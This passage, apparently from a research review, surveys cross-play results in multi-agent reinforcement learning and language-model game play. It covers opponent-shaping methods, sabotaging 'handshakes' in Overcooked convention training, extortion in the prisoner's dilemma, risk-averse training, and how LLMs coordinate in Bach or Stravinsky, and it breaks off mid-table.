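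Two later algorithms also produced agents that did well in the Coin Game with others trained by the same algorithm. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) tested ten seeds of an algorithm that shapes its partner's behavior by influencing the partner's estimates of each action's value. The agents averaged about 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) matched ten seeds of each method with ten of another, and the agents trained with their new method also cooperated with each other. Both results are averages over seeds, which could hide a few exploitative agents, but LOQA's average is close enough to the maximum that widespread failure is unlikely.

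The Coin Game may make reciprocity unusually easy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* points out that the players' positions often reveal what they have just done. If both players are on the same coin, for example, one of them has probably just gone after the other's coin. An agent can therefore punish a defection without remembering it, which would not be possible in many other games.

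### SHAPER and M-FOS in a harder game

The same paper paired three opponent-shaping methods in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where memory matters more. Players move around an 8×8 grid, see only part of it and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits another with a beam, they play the prisoner's dilemma, and each player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating.

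The SHAPER, M-FOS and GS agents all learned by playing many times against ordinary learners. SHAPER and M-FOS have memory and can change their behaviour during an encounter, but GS has no memory. No agent changed its network in the cross-play test. Each cell gives the row agent's score, averaged over five seeds.

| Row agent | With SHAPER | With GS | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
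| GS | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

When SHAPER played M-FOS, SHAPER scored 7.32 and M-FOS scored 5.08. Each scored less than half of what it earned with a partner trained by the same method. Two ordinary learners that trained together scored 5.56 each while mostly collecting defect coins, so SHAPER and M-FOS as a pair did little better than agents that had never learned to cooperate.

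SHAPER lost about 9 points and M-FOS about 11, but their scores differed by only about 2, so exploitation can explain little of the loss. The paper does not report which coins the agents collected when paired, so it is unclear from the scores whether they misread each other or each insisted on a better outcome for itself.

These agents trained only with ordinary learners, so the scores on the diagonal are not self-play scores in the usual sense. SHAPER agents still scored 16.48 together, which suggests that a training method can give agents compatible behaviour even if they never train together. However, GS agents scored exactly zero with each other, presumably because they never completed an interaction.

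SHAPER and GS agents both did much better with each other than with agents trained by their own algorithm. Pairing different algorithms can therefore help as well as hurt, though SHAPER and GS are the only such pair in this small matrix.

### Agents that keep learning while they play

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested agents that keep learning during an encounter. They trained one network to update another network's policy, and called the resulting learning rule DUOS. In the prisoner's dilemma, a DUOS agent starts with a random policy, plays 50 matches of 20 rounds with one partner, and updates its policy after each match. It observes both players' actions but not the partner's policy or payoffs. Different seeds produce different learning rules.

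When two agents used a rule from the same seed, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Lee and colleagues describe the results for different seeds only as similar, but their scores allow a rough check. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points a round in this version, which is the highest average a pair can reach. Same-seed and different-seed pairings together averaged 2.93. Even if the same-seed pairings made up half of that average and scored 3, the different-seed pairings would have averaged 2.86, so any loss from changing the seed must be small.

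Several features of the training could explain this. Self-play made up 40% of the initial training, and both agents received credit for the pair's average payoff, so every seed learned under the same welfare function. The other 60% used ordinary learners and fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues also found that agents trained against a mixed pool learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. DUOS agents also get far more practice at repairing cooperation than most agents, because they start every encounter with random policies that are likely to clash.

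### A tournament between learning methods

Lee and colleagues then ran DUOS against other methods in five games. One was a game of pure conflict, where players can't gain by cooperating. The table shows average payoffs in three of the others, with DUOS's payoff first. The versions of LOLA and POLA used here estimate their partner's policy from its actions.

| DUOS's partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
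|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.93, 2.93 | 2.92, 2.92 | 3.79, 3.79 |
| LOLA | 2.58, 2.76 | 2.44, 2.54 | 3.56, 3.47 |
| SHAPER | 1.93, 2.13 | 0.07, 0.27 | 3.46, 3.34 |
| M-FOS | 1.73, 2.00 | 0.11, 0.30 | 3.71, 3.57 |
| POLA | 1.28, 1.48 | 0.51, 0.73 | 3.63, 3.57 |
| Ordinary learner | 3.96, 0.90 | 3.51, 1.74 | 3.36, 2.49 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma each have one obvious cooperative outcome, worth 4 to each player in the stag hunt and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. DUOS and the other shaping methods came fairly close to the cooperative payoff in the stag hunt but mostly fell far short of it in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects its partner to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma always gains in the current round by defecting. Agreement on what cooperation looks like therefore does not seem to be enough when each player has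 an incentive to defect.

M-FOS and POLA scored very badly even against copies of themselves in this prisoner's dilemma, so their low scores with other methods reflect little lost cooperation. However, M-FOS reached almost full cooperation in a separate test where its training included other M-FOS learners. DUOS cooperated with other DUOS agents but lost much of that benefit with most other shaping methods.

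In Chicken, with the payoffs from the earlier table, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER and M-FOS kept going straight and DUOS did not give way, so they mostly crashed.

Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself. It learned to give way to M-FOS and earned 0.98 a round, nearly nine times the 0.11 earned by the version that insisted. Almost all the combined gain went to M-FOS, which earned about 3.87 a round, consistent with the trade-off described earlier between insisting and giving way.

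The Coin Game results are weak evidence about whether DUOS agents from different seeds are compatible, because DUOS had not learned to cooperate there. Its agents averaged a reward of 0.014 per step with each other, and the rule behaved almost exactly like an ordinary learning algorithm. A variant trained only in self-play averaged 0.075.

### Methods that did not reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether the rival methods matched their published results. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which had looked promising in the Coin Game, because they could not reproduce either method's results in the prisoner's dilemma. LOQA learned its published policy in one seed in three with the paper's settings and in none with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six seeds.

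These failures do not show that the original results were wrong. No code was released for Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment and the paper does not give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method and try two sets of payoffs. They also did not repeat either method's Coin Game matrix. Still, a developer working from the same papers would face the same difficulties and might end up with an agent that does not cooperate at all.

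Some methods that stayed in the tournament also varied between seeds. Only one of three SHAPER seeds passed its check in the prisoner's dilemma. When M-FOS learners trained together in the Coin Game, two seeds scored 29.95 and 25.98 over a full encounter, while the third scored -3.48. The third pair had failed to cooperate even in self-play, which is hard to see from the average of the three scores.

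Wolski and colleagues found that changing the implementation made little difference in Yokai, but only after excluding versions that did badly in self-play. For opponent-shaping methods, whether a new implementation learns to cooperate at all may matter more than whether two successful ones are compatible.

### Who loses when cooperation fails

In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, most pairings of different shaping methods left both agents with similarly low scores. DUOS, LOLA, POLA, SHAPER, COALA-PG and two versions of M-FOS formed 21 such pairings. In most of them, both agents averaged below 2 a round, and no agent averaged above 2.76 in any pairing. The two agents' averages never differed by more than 0.27.

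Miscoordination only partly describes these shared losses. A player in the lever game can safely adopt the other's choice, but an agent that cooperated unconditionally with one trained by these shaping methods might be exploited. The agents are probably stuck because each defects in response to the other or holds out for a better deal, though the scores alone cannot show which.

Exploitation is much clearer when a shaping method meets an ordinary learner. M-FOS averaged 3.88 to the learner's 1.08, and DUOS averaged 3.96 to its 0.90. By the end of its encounters with DUOS, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replaced DUOS with a fixed copy of its final policy from the start, the learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore had to change its behaviour over time to draw the learner into cooperating.

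Losses in the Coin Game were also more one-sided. SHAPER averaged 0.127 a step against DUOS, which averaged -0.373, and 0.032 against M-FOS, which averaged -0.298. The combined score of SHAPER and M-FOS was negative, which in this version means they took each other's coins more often than their own.

Changing only the seed had inconsistent effects. BRS seeds cooperated with each other in the Coin Game, and DUOS seeds did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but POLA's Coin Game seeds divided into exploiters and agents they could exploit. The two exploitative POLA seeds were no better off with copies of themselves, so a developer who tested them that way would have noticed a problem. The four cooperative seeds would have passed the same test, which would not have revealed how easily another agent could exploit them.

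## Training agents to cooperate with strangers

In self-play, an agent practises only in the situations that it and its training partner create. Most methods for improving cross-play widen the range of situations by varying the partner's behaviour, the partner's motives or the layout of the game. Researchers have tested most of these methods only in common-payoff games.

A common approach has two stages. A developer trains a set of partners P, then trains a new agent to do well with all of them:

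maximise E J(π, π′), with π′ drawn at random from P

The new agent needs memory to work out from the first few moves what kind of partner it has. Its training partners also have to differ in ways that affect cooperation, and separate self-play runs do not always produce such differences.

### Handshakes and sabotage

Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot, yet each could work well with the other's partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore use cross-play to judge whether two conventions differ. They train conventions one at a time, rewarding each new one for a high score in self-play and penalising it for a high score with the most compatible earlier convention.

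An agent can meet this objective without finding a new way to play if it learns to recognise strangers and sabotage games with them. Sarkar and colleagues give an example from the cooking game Overcooked. One cook first puts a plate in an odd place, and its training partner picks the plate up. If the plate stays where it is, the partner must be a stranger, so the cook stops cooperating. This "handshake" barely lowers the original pair's score. The resulting conventions have low cross-play scores even if they all involve cooking in the same way, and training with them is poor practice for playing with strangers who are trying to help.

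Sarkar and colleagues counter this with mixed-play. A practice game begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switches to pure self-play at a random moment. Only the rewards after the switch count. A cook that sees an untouched plate may now be about to play with its own partner, so sabotage would lower its reward. The full objective is to maximise

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*) + β J_M(πₙ, π*)

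where πₙ is the new convention, π* is the most compatible earlier one, J_M is the mixed-play reward, and α and β are weights.

They tested the effect of β in a game where two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table describes the second convention they trained.

| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line |
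|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | -0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the agent sabotaged about one in six cross-play games and also played worse with its own partner. Too much mixed-play made it less distinctive, and it earned a perfect score in 24% of its games with the first convention.

The method also helped agents cooperate with people. In one Overcooked kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on mixed-play conventions and 2.48 with one trained on conventions produced without mixed-play. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25.

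Mixed-play takes only one starting point for self-play from each practice game. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) uses a simulator to start self-play from any state that cross-play reaches. In the paper's test, two agents had to meet at one of four checkpoints, and either could sabotage the game by leaving the map. Agents sabotaged 59% of cross-play games without mixed-play, 9% with it and 1.1% with the simulated version. Most of the sabotage under ordinary mixed-play came from the last of the eight agents trained, which left the map in 57% of its games. The simulated version scored lower in self-play, with 21.50 compared with 30.67 for ordinary mixed-play.

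Less sabotage did not clearly produce better training partners. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues replaced the exact simulator with a learned model of the game, then used each method's population to train a new agent. With unfamiliar partners, the new agents averaged 5.66 dishes if they had trained with the population made without mixed-play, 5.11 with the mixed-play population and 5.80 with the population made using the learned model. However, the unfamiliar partners came from the same three methods, so some of them may have been saboteurs too. The clearer benefit of the learned model is that the number of real games needed for each training step stays constant as the population grows, while the other two methods need more with every partner added.

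Both of these studies used only common-payoff games. In a mixed-motive game, a low score with a stranger doesn't necessarily indicate bad faith. A tit-for-tat agent also lowers the pair's total reward when it retaliates against a defection, and the threat of retaliation helps sustain cooperation. Using mixed-play to maximise the pair's total reward would train agents to resume cooperation immediately after a defection, which could remove the retaliation that protects them from exploitation.

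### One partner in many layouts

Training a population of partners takes a lot of compute, and the resulting agent may have learned only one version of the task. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary self-play but changes the layout in every game.

In one example, two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. In a fixed layout, one training run may settle on red going up and blue going down, while another settles on the reverse. If the squares and starting positions keep moving, a rule like "red goes up" stops working. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 with partners trained from other random seeds, on a layout that neither had seen. An ideal agent that always responded correctly to its partner would score 0.955.

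Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained agents on these kitchens, leaving out the five layouts that researchers normally use. Their agents still did better in cross-play on those five layouts than agents that had trained on them, including agents trained with a varied pool of partners. On 100 new kitchens, methods that were designed for unfamiliar partners but trained on a single layout scored zero. Extra training on one kitchen improved cross-play there but made the agents worse in new kitchens.

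In a study with 80 people, the varied-layout agents scored higher than agents trained with a partner pool but lower than agents trained with E3T, which adds randomness to the training partner's actions. But participants rated the varied-layout agents as more cooperative. These agents collided with people least often, and Jha and colleagues suggest the agents had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way.

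Some conventions, such as always moving clockwise, apply in every layout, and agents trained from different seeds might all happen to learn the same one. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different algorithms, and their own agents still did well.

They did not test a mixed-motive game. Varying the payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky would prevent agents from simply learning to choose B. But agents trained with different welfare functions could still disagree in every new version of the game.

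### Partners with different motives

Developers can also vary what the training partners want. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a measure from psychology called Social Value Orientation. They represent the split of rewards as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and give each agent a preferred angle θ*. The agent then maximises its own reward minus a penalty, w × |θ* − θ|. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° aims for equal rewards and 90° is purely altruistic.

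Each population had 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The games were Clean Up, described earlier, and HarvestPatch, in which a patch of apples never grows back once someone has taken its last apple. Populations with varied angles had a higher median return than those in which all agents shared an angle (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up). Purely altruistic populations earned the highest total in HarvestPatch, but most of the reward went to a few agents.

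This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The best varied populations had an average angle of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so strong but incomplete altruism might explain some of the advantage. They also measured each agent within its own training population, so the results don't show how the agents would treat strangers.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few direct tests of partner diversity in mixed-motive games in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained partners with different social value orientations, trained a selfish agent to respond to them, then paired that agent with unfamiliar bots from Melting Pot. Training with diverse partners improved play with the new bots in the stag hunt and Chicken, where the agent learned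 to adjust to its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned a single policy that ignored what its partner did, and it played poorly with the new bots.

The payoffs suggest why. Each cell gives the agent's payoff for cooperating, then for defecting.

| Game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Chicken | 3 or 5 | 2 or 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |

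A varied pool of training partners is useful only if the agent's best response differs between them. In the stag hunt, an agent does best to match its partner's action, while in Chicken it does best to choose the opposite one. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates or defects. If some training partners nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect, the agent therefore gains nothing by finding out which kind it has. But the unfamiliar bots included tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players, which respond to defection by defecting in later rounds, reducing the agent's later payoffs.

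### From best response to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues used a pool that met this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy used random values for the five cooperation probabilities described earlier, so some rewarded cooperation and others did not. The agents received no label identifying their partner, so they had to work out its strategy from its moves.

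With this mixed pool, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they were told at the start whether they faced another learner or a particular fixed strategy. Both results held on average across ten seeds. (For one of the two learning algorithms, removing the pool also meant changing the data used before the main training, so that comparison altered two things at once.)

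Another set of experiments broke the process into steps. In this version, each agent scored 1 per round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner scored -1.

An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and play the best response to it. It cooperated with partners that made cooperation worthwhile and defected against the others.

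That skill can be exploited. Suppose a partner cooperates in three rounds out of four as long as the agent always cooperates, and otherwise defects permanently. By always cooperating, the agent averages 0.5 a round, which is better than the 0 it would get from lasting defection. The partner averages 1.25. This is extortion, because the partner makes cooperation worthwhile for the agent but keeps more of the gain. Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. With one algorithm, the extortionist averaged about 1.25, though its strategy was more complicated than the one in this example.

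Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extortionists together. Within a game, each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and training then reinforced this change. With the researchers' own algorithm, the pair moved steadily towards cooperation. With a standard algorithm, some pairs cooperated at first but later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

This explains why naming the partner prevented cooperation. When an agent is told who its partner is, it has less need to learn from the partner's moves, so those moves influence its behavior less. Neither agent can then pressure the other.

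The learners that cooperated had trained together, so this is a self-play result in a mixed-motive game. The only separately produced partners were the fixed strategies. The results for DUOS, which also trained with a mixture of partners, give some reason to hope that the learners would cooperate with partners trained from other seeds, but less reason to hope that they would cooperate with partners trained by other algorithms.

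### Probing before giving way

An agent trained with partners that each follow one fixed convention learns to adopt its partner's convention. It has no reason to suggest a better one, because none of its training partners could have switched to it. *ConventionPlay* adds training partners that can switch conventions.

The method first trains a population in self-play and uses the cross-play matrix to group its members by convention. It then trains adaptive partners, each of which can follow several of the conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. To do well, it has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and steer the partner towards the most valuable of those.

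The tests used a repeated matching game, a game in which players meet at landmarks, and a manufacturing task in which two players choose tools to build an object. The paper reports gains of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed partners when conventions differed in value. The table gives average scores when every convention had a different value. "Best earlier method" is the highest score among several earlier methods, including Sarkar and colleagues' mixed-play method.

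| Game | Fixed partners, best earlier method | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best earlier method | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Manufacturing | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's largest gain came in the manufacturing task, where agents trained by other methods often waited for each other to commit. A follower that has practised only with leaders can deadlock when it meets another follower. ConventionPlay agents broke the deadlock by trying something instead of waiting.

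An agent loses a little by probing a partner that can't adapt. In the matching game, ConventionPlay agents probed a fixed partner for three to six rounds before matching it, while most other agents matched it within one to three. The loss can also be larger than the paper's range suggests. In a version of the manufacturing task where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best rival.

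Both players received the same reward in all these games, so steering a partner towards the best convention helped both equally. The tests therefore do not show what would happen if the agents preferred different conventions and each tried to steer the other towards its own.

### Preparing for an unreliable partner

An agent can become too dependent on its partner's effort, as well as on its partner's habits. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies games where players share a reward, but each player's work reduces its own payoff. For example, a job might give both players 1 if at least one of them works, with 0.4 subtracted from the payoff of anyone who works.

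| | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| Rest | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the first player works while the second rests, and in another they swap roles. Both equilibria succeed in self-play. If two players that learned to rest meet in cross-play, they get nothing.

Qu and colleagues' method, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), trains each agent against a slightly worse version of its partner. The agent maximises

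min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y)]

where U is its expected payoff, x is its own policy, y is the partner's real policy and p is the policy of an imaginary adversary. The KL term measures how far the adversary departs from the partner. When τ is small, even minor departures add a large penalty for the adversary, so it has to behave much like the real partner. When τ is large, it can behave much worse. A second network plays the adversary during training.

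A resting player depends entirely on its partner's work, so a small chance that the partner will also rest makes resting less attractive. For a class of symmetric two-player games like this one, with some randomness in each player's choices, Qu and colleagues prove that the players' costs differ by at most δ at every equilibrium if τ exceeds C/δ². The constant C depends on the game and the amount of randomness. Equal effort can still be wasteful, since the players' combined payoff in the example is 1.2 if both always work and 1.6 if only one does.

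The main experiment was a cooking game on a 5×5 grid. Both agents earned 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in the pot. There was a penalty of 0.2 points for the moving agent on each move, and of 2 points for a collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with SRPO and 30 with independent PPO, then tested every pairing. In all 30 independent PPO runs, one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other. The cross-play matrix for independent PPO has a checkerboard pattern because some pairings matched two idle agents. In the SRPO pairs, both agents worked, and their scores were higher in training and dropped very little in cross-play.

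This is direct evidence from a mixed-motive game with separately trained partners, where other remedies fell short. Qu and colleagues trained one agent with a pool of 30 partners taken from self-play, and it learned to leave the work to them. Adding randomness during training, which nearly closed the gap in two-player Hanabi, did not solve the problem either.

SRPO takes roughly twice as long to train when every agent has its own adversary. In a game where two agents chase a third, it performed somewhat worse in training but better in cross-play. Qu and colleagues also applied it to pairs of small language models that debate maths problems. In the pairing that benefited most, the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose from 71.0% to 84.8%. However, the debate experiment used only one training run for each model and method.

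### Whose convention prevails

Mixed-play and varied layouts mainly address accidental mismatches. They can discourage handshakes or make an agent less dependent on which way its training partner moved, but they give two agents no way to choose an outcome when their rewards favor different ones.

SRPO goes a little further. In the cooking game, each agent would prefer the other to do the work, and training ends this conflict by making both contribute. This requires an equal arrangement that both can reach. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a completely cautious row player would choose B a third of the time, which guarantees it an average of 4/3 whatever its partner does. A completely cautious column player would choose B two thirds of the time, which guarantees it an average of 2/3. Each does better than in a deadlock but worse than if it accepted the other's norm, which would give the row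 player 2 and the column player 1.

Training with a varied pool of partners could settle the dispute. If some partners always chose B and others always chose S, a new agent would learn to match either. But it would also give a stubborn partner its preferred outcome every time, which is the weakness Stastny and colleagues found in flexible agents.

ConventionPlay's probing would let an agent hold out for its preferred outcome before giving way. But with separate rewards, the row player would probe for B and the column player for S. Whichever held out longer would get its preferred outcome, so developers would again have a reason to train stubborn agents.

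Weis and colleagues describe learning agents that put pressure on each other, which is closer to real bargaining because each agent both influences its partner and responds to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this pressure led the agents to cooperate equally, the obvious compromise when each wants more than half of the gain. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it could lead to B, to S or to alternation between them, and agents from separate runs might learn to press for different outcomes.

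## Cross-play between language models

The small networks in most cross-play research learn their conventions only from each other's play. Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of text, much of which is the same across developers. This pretraining could give models from different companies a shared sense of which option stands out, much as most of Schelling's students thought of Grand Central station. But each developer then uses its own examples and rewards to train its model to be a useful assistant. Differences in this later training and in model size could give models different habits of trusting, retaliating and giving way.

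Self-play also has a slightly different meaning for language models. Two copies of a model come from the same training run, but in these tests they have not practised the game together, and neither have two models from different developers. If two models do worse together than each does with a copy of itself, the cause is more likely to be a difference in their habits than a private code that one pair developed.

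### Focal points from shared text

Coding agents from different companies wrote largely compatible programs for Overcooked and Yokai, which hints that the agents share assumptions. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions using 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players succeed if they choose the same answer without communicating. The score is based on the chance that two randomly chosen players match, as in the lever game.

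The main comparison used seven models: three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), two versions of Qwen 2 with 72 billion, and GPT-oss in two sizes. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did. When asked for the answer most culturally relevant to humans, the mixed group did as well as people or better, so the models had common knowledge that they did not use by default.

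More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. That rule works only if both players see the options in the same order. Alphabetical order failed in a similar way in the cat and dog game when one model read the game in German.

None of these questions involves a conflict of interest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, many of which do involve such a conflict. Scores in coordination games were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the similarity to pretraining and the differences to later training. This is plausible, but the study tested only finished models, so it cannot separate the two causes.

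### What copies of one model achieve

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each of 13 models coordinates with a copy of itself in a single round without communication. Each copy knew that its partner was the same model. Scores range from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and 0 means the pair did only as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

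In five of seven kinds of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and Bach or Stravinsky. The other 11 models were smaller and had downloadable weights. Several of them did well in games where players had to choose the same action but badly where they had to choose different ones. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 in a game that rewards players for choosing different actions.

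Identical habits help two players match but make it harder for them to take different roles. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports an extreme example, in which Qwen2.5-32B played 50 rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with a copy of itself, always giving its most probable answer. Both copies alternated between the two options but in opposite orders, so they mismatched in every round and scored zero. A different partner might have broken this pattern.

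Sinishaw and colleagues did not pair different models, and their players knew something about their partner that a stranger would not. Their results therefore cannot show a cross-play gap in either direction.

### Twelve pairings of four models

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* compares self-play with cross-play in four models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For cross-play, the researchers paired each model with every other in both seats, giving 12 ordered pairings. Each pairing played four games of 50 rounds in three modes: answering with one word, reasoning step by step first, and reasoning privately first. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

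They measured how far each player's mix of actions was from the nearest equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a distance of 0 means both players always defected, and 2 means both always cooperated. The table gives the range of average distances when the models answered with one word.

| Game | Six pairings with Llama-3-8B | Six pairings of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.07 to 0.09 | 2.00 |
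| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.18 |
| Stag hunt | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Matching pennies | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every pairing that included the 8B model ended in mutual defection, although the larger model in each pairing always cooperated with a copy of itself. The larger models cooperated with each other in all ten runs of every pairing.

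Bach or Stravinsky shows little sign of a cross-play failure. Nearly all pairings settled on the outcome that favoured the first player, which was also the first option listed, and three of the four models did the same when playing copies of themselves. The distance alone would not have shown this, because with the paper's payoffs it is 0.33 both for two players that take turns perfectly and for two that alternate in opposite orders and earn nothing.

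In matching pennies, one player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ. The larger models switched actions in step with each other, but pairings with the 8B model broke this pattern. Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, so this disruption was not a loss of cooperation.

The paper tabulates cross-play results only for one-word answers. It reports that step-by-step reasoning weakened both patterns in the prisoner's dilemma and that results varied widely between runs. For example, Llama-3-70B always cooperated with a copy of itself when it answered immediately but almost always defected when it reasoned first.

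### One defector or a clash of conventions

The prisoner's dilemma results can look like the failures in Hanabi. In this version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earns each player 1.

| | Llama-3-8B | Any larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Any larger model | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Across the four models, self-play averages 2.5 and cross-play averages 2, a gap of 0.5. Without Llama-3-8B, the gap is zero. When conventions clash, both agents do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. Here, the 8B model did just as badly with its own copy, so only its partner scored lower in cross-play than in self-play.

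The larger models also responded sensibly when they stopped cooperating with a partner that kept defecting, as tit-for-tat would. The paper calls the effect contagious, but each game had only two players, so the result shows retaliation, not defection spreading through a group.

The larger models' agreement depended heavily on wording. In further self-play tests, the researchers removed the game's name, rescaled the payoffs and then relabelled the actions "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the first player's cooperation rate before and after all these changes.

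| Actions | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the larger models, almost all of the drop came with the new labels. The word "Cooperate" seems to have been a shared focal point for them. The 8B model was the only reliable defector, and it stopped defecting reliably once the name was removed.

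There is some evidence about where these habits came from. The researchers measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured cooperating. The version with only pretraining favoured cooperation almost entirely by its final layer. The version with later training favoured defecting for about three quarters of its layers, then strongly favoured cooperating, and returned to favouring defecting in its final layer. This fits the idea that models start out similar because they learn from common text, and that later training makes them differ, but the researchers compared versions of only one model.

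### Taking turns

Incompatible habits show more clearly in turn-taking. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, published in final form in 2025, had GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play ten-round games in every pairing. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, when both players choose the same option, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7.

When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. It matched its partner's choice in half the rounds and averaged 5 points a round, whereas alternating would have earned each player an average of 8.5. When the researchers asked, it correctly predicted its partner's next move from the fifth round onwards, but it did not act on the prediction. It began alternating only when they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

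This change also helped in an experiment with 195 people. Those who played with the version that predicted first matched more often and scored higher in Bach or Stravinsky. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly, but people's scores there did not detectably change.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the prompt included a note that the other player might make mistakes. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change behavior that a small network would need further training to change, and two developers who use the same model with different prompts may end up with incompatible agents.

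*FAIRGAME* (2025) reports mixed results for slightly newer models in this game. By the end of repeated play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

### Habits of retaliation

Affonso's data show how differently newer models respond to a partner's last move in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected |
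|---|---|---|
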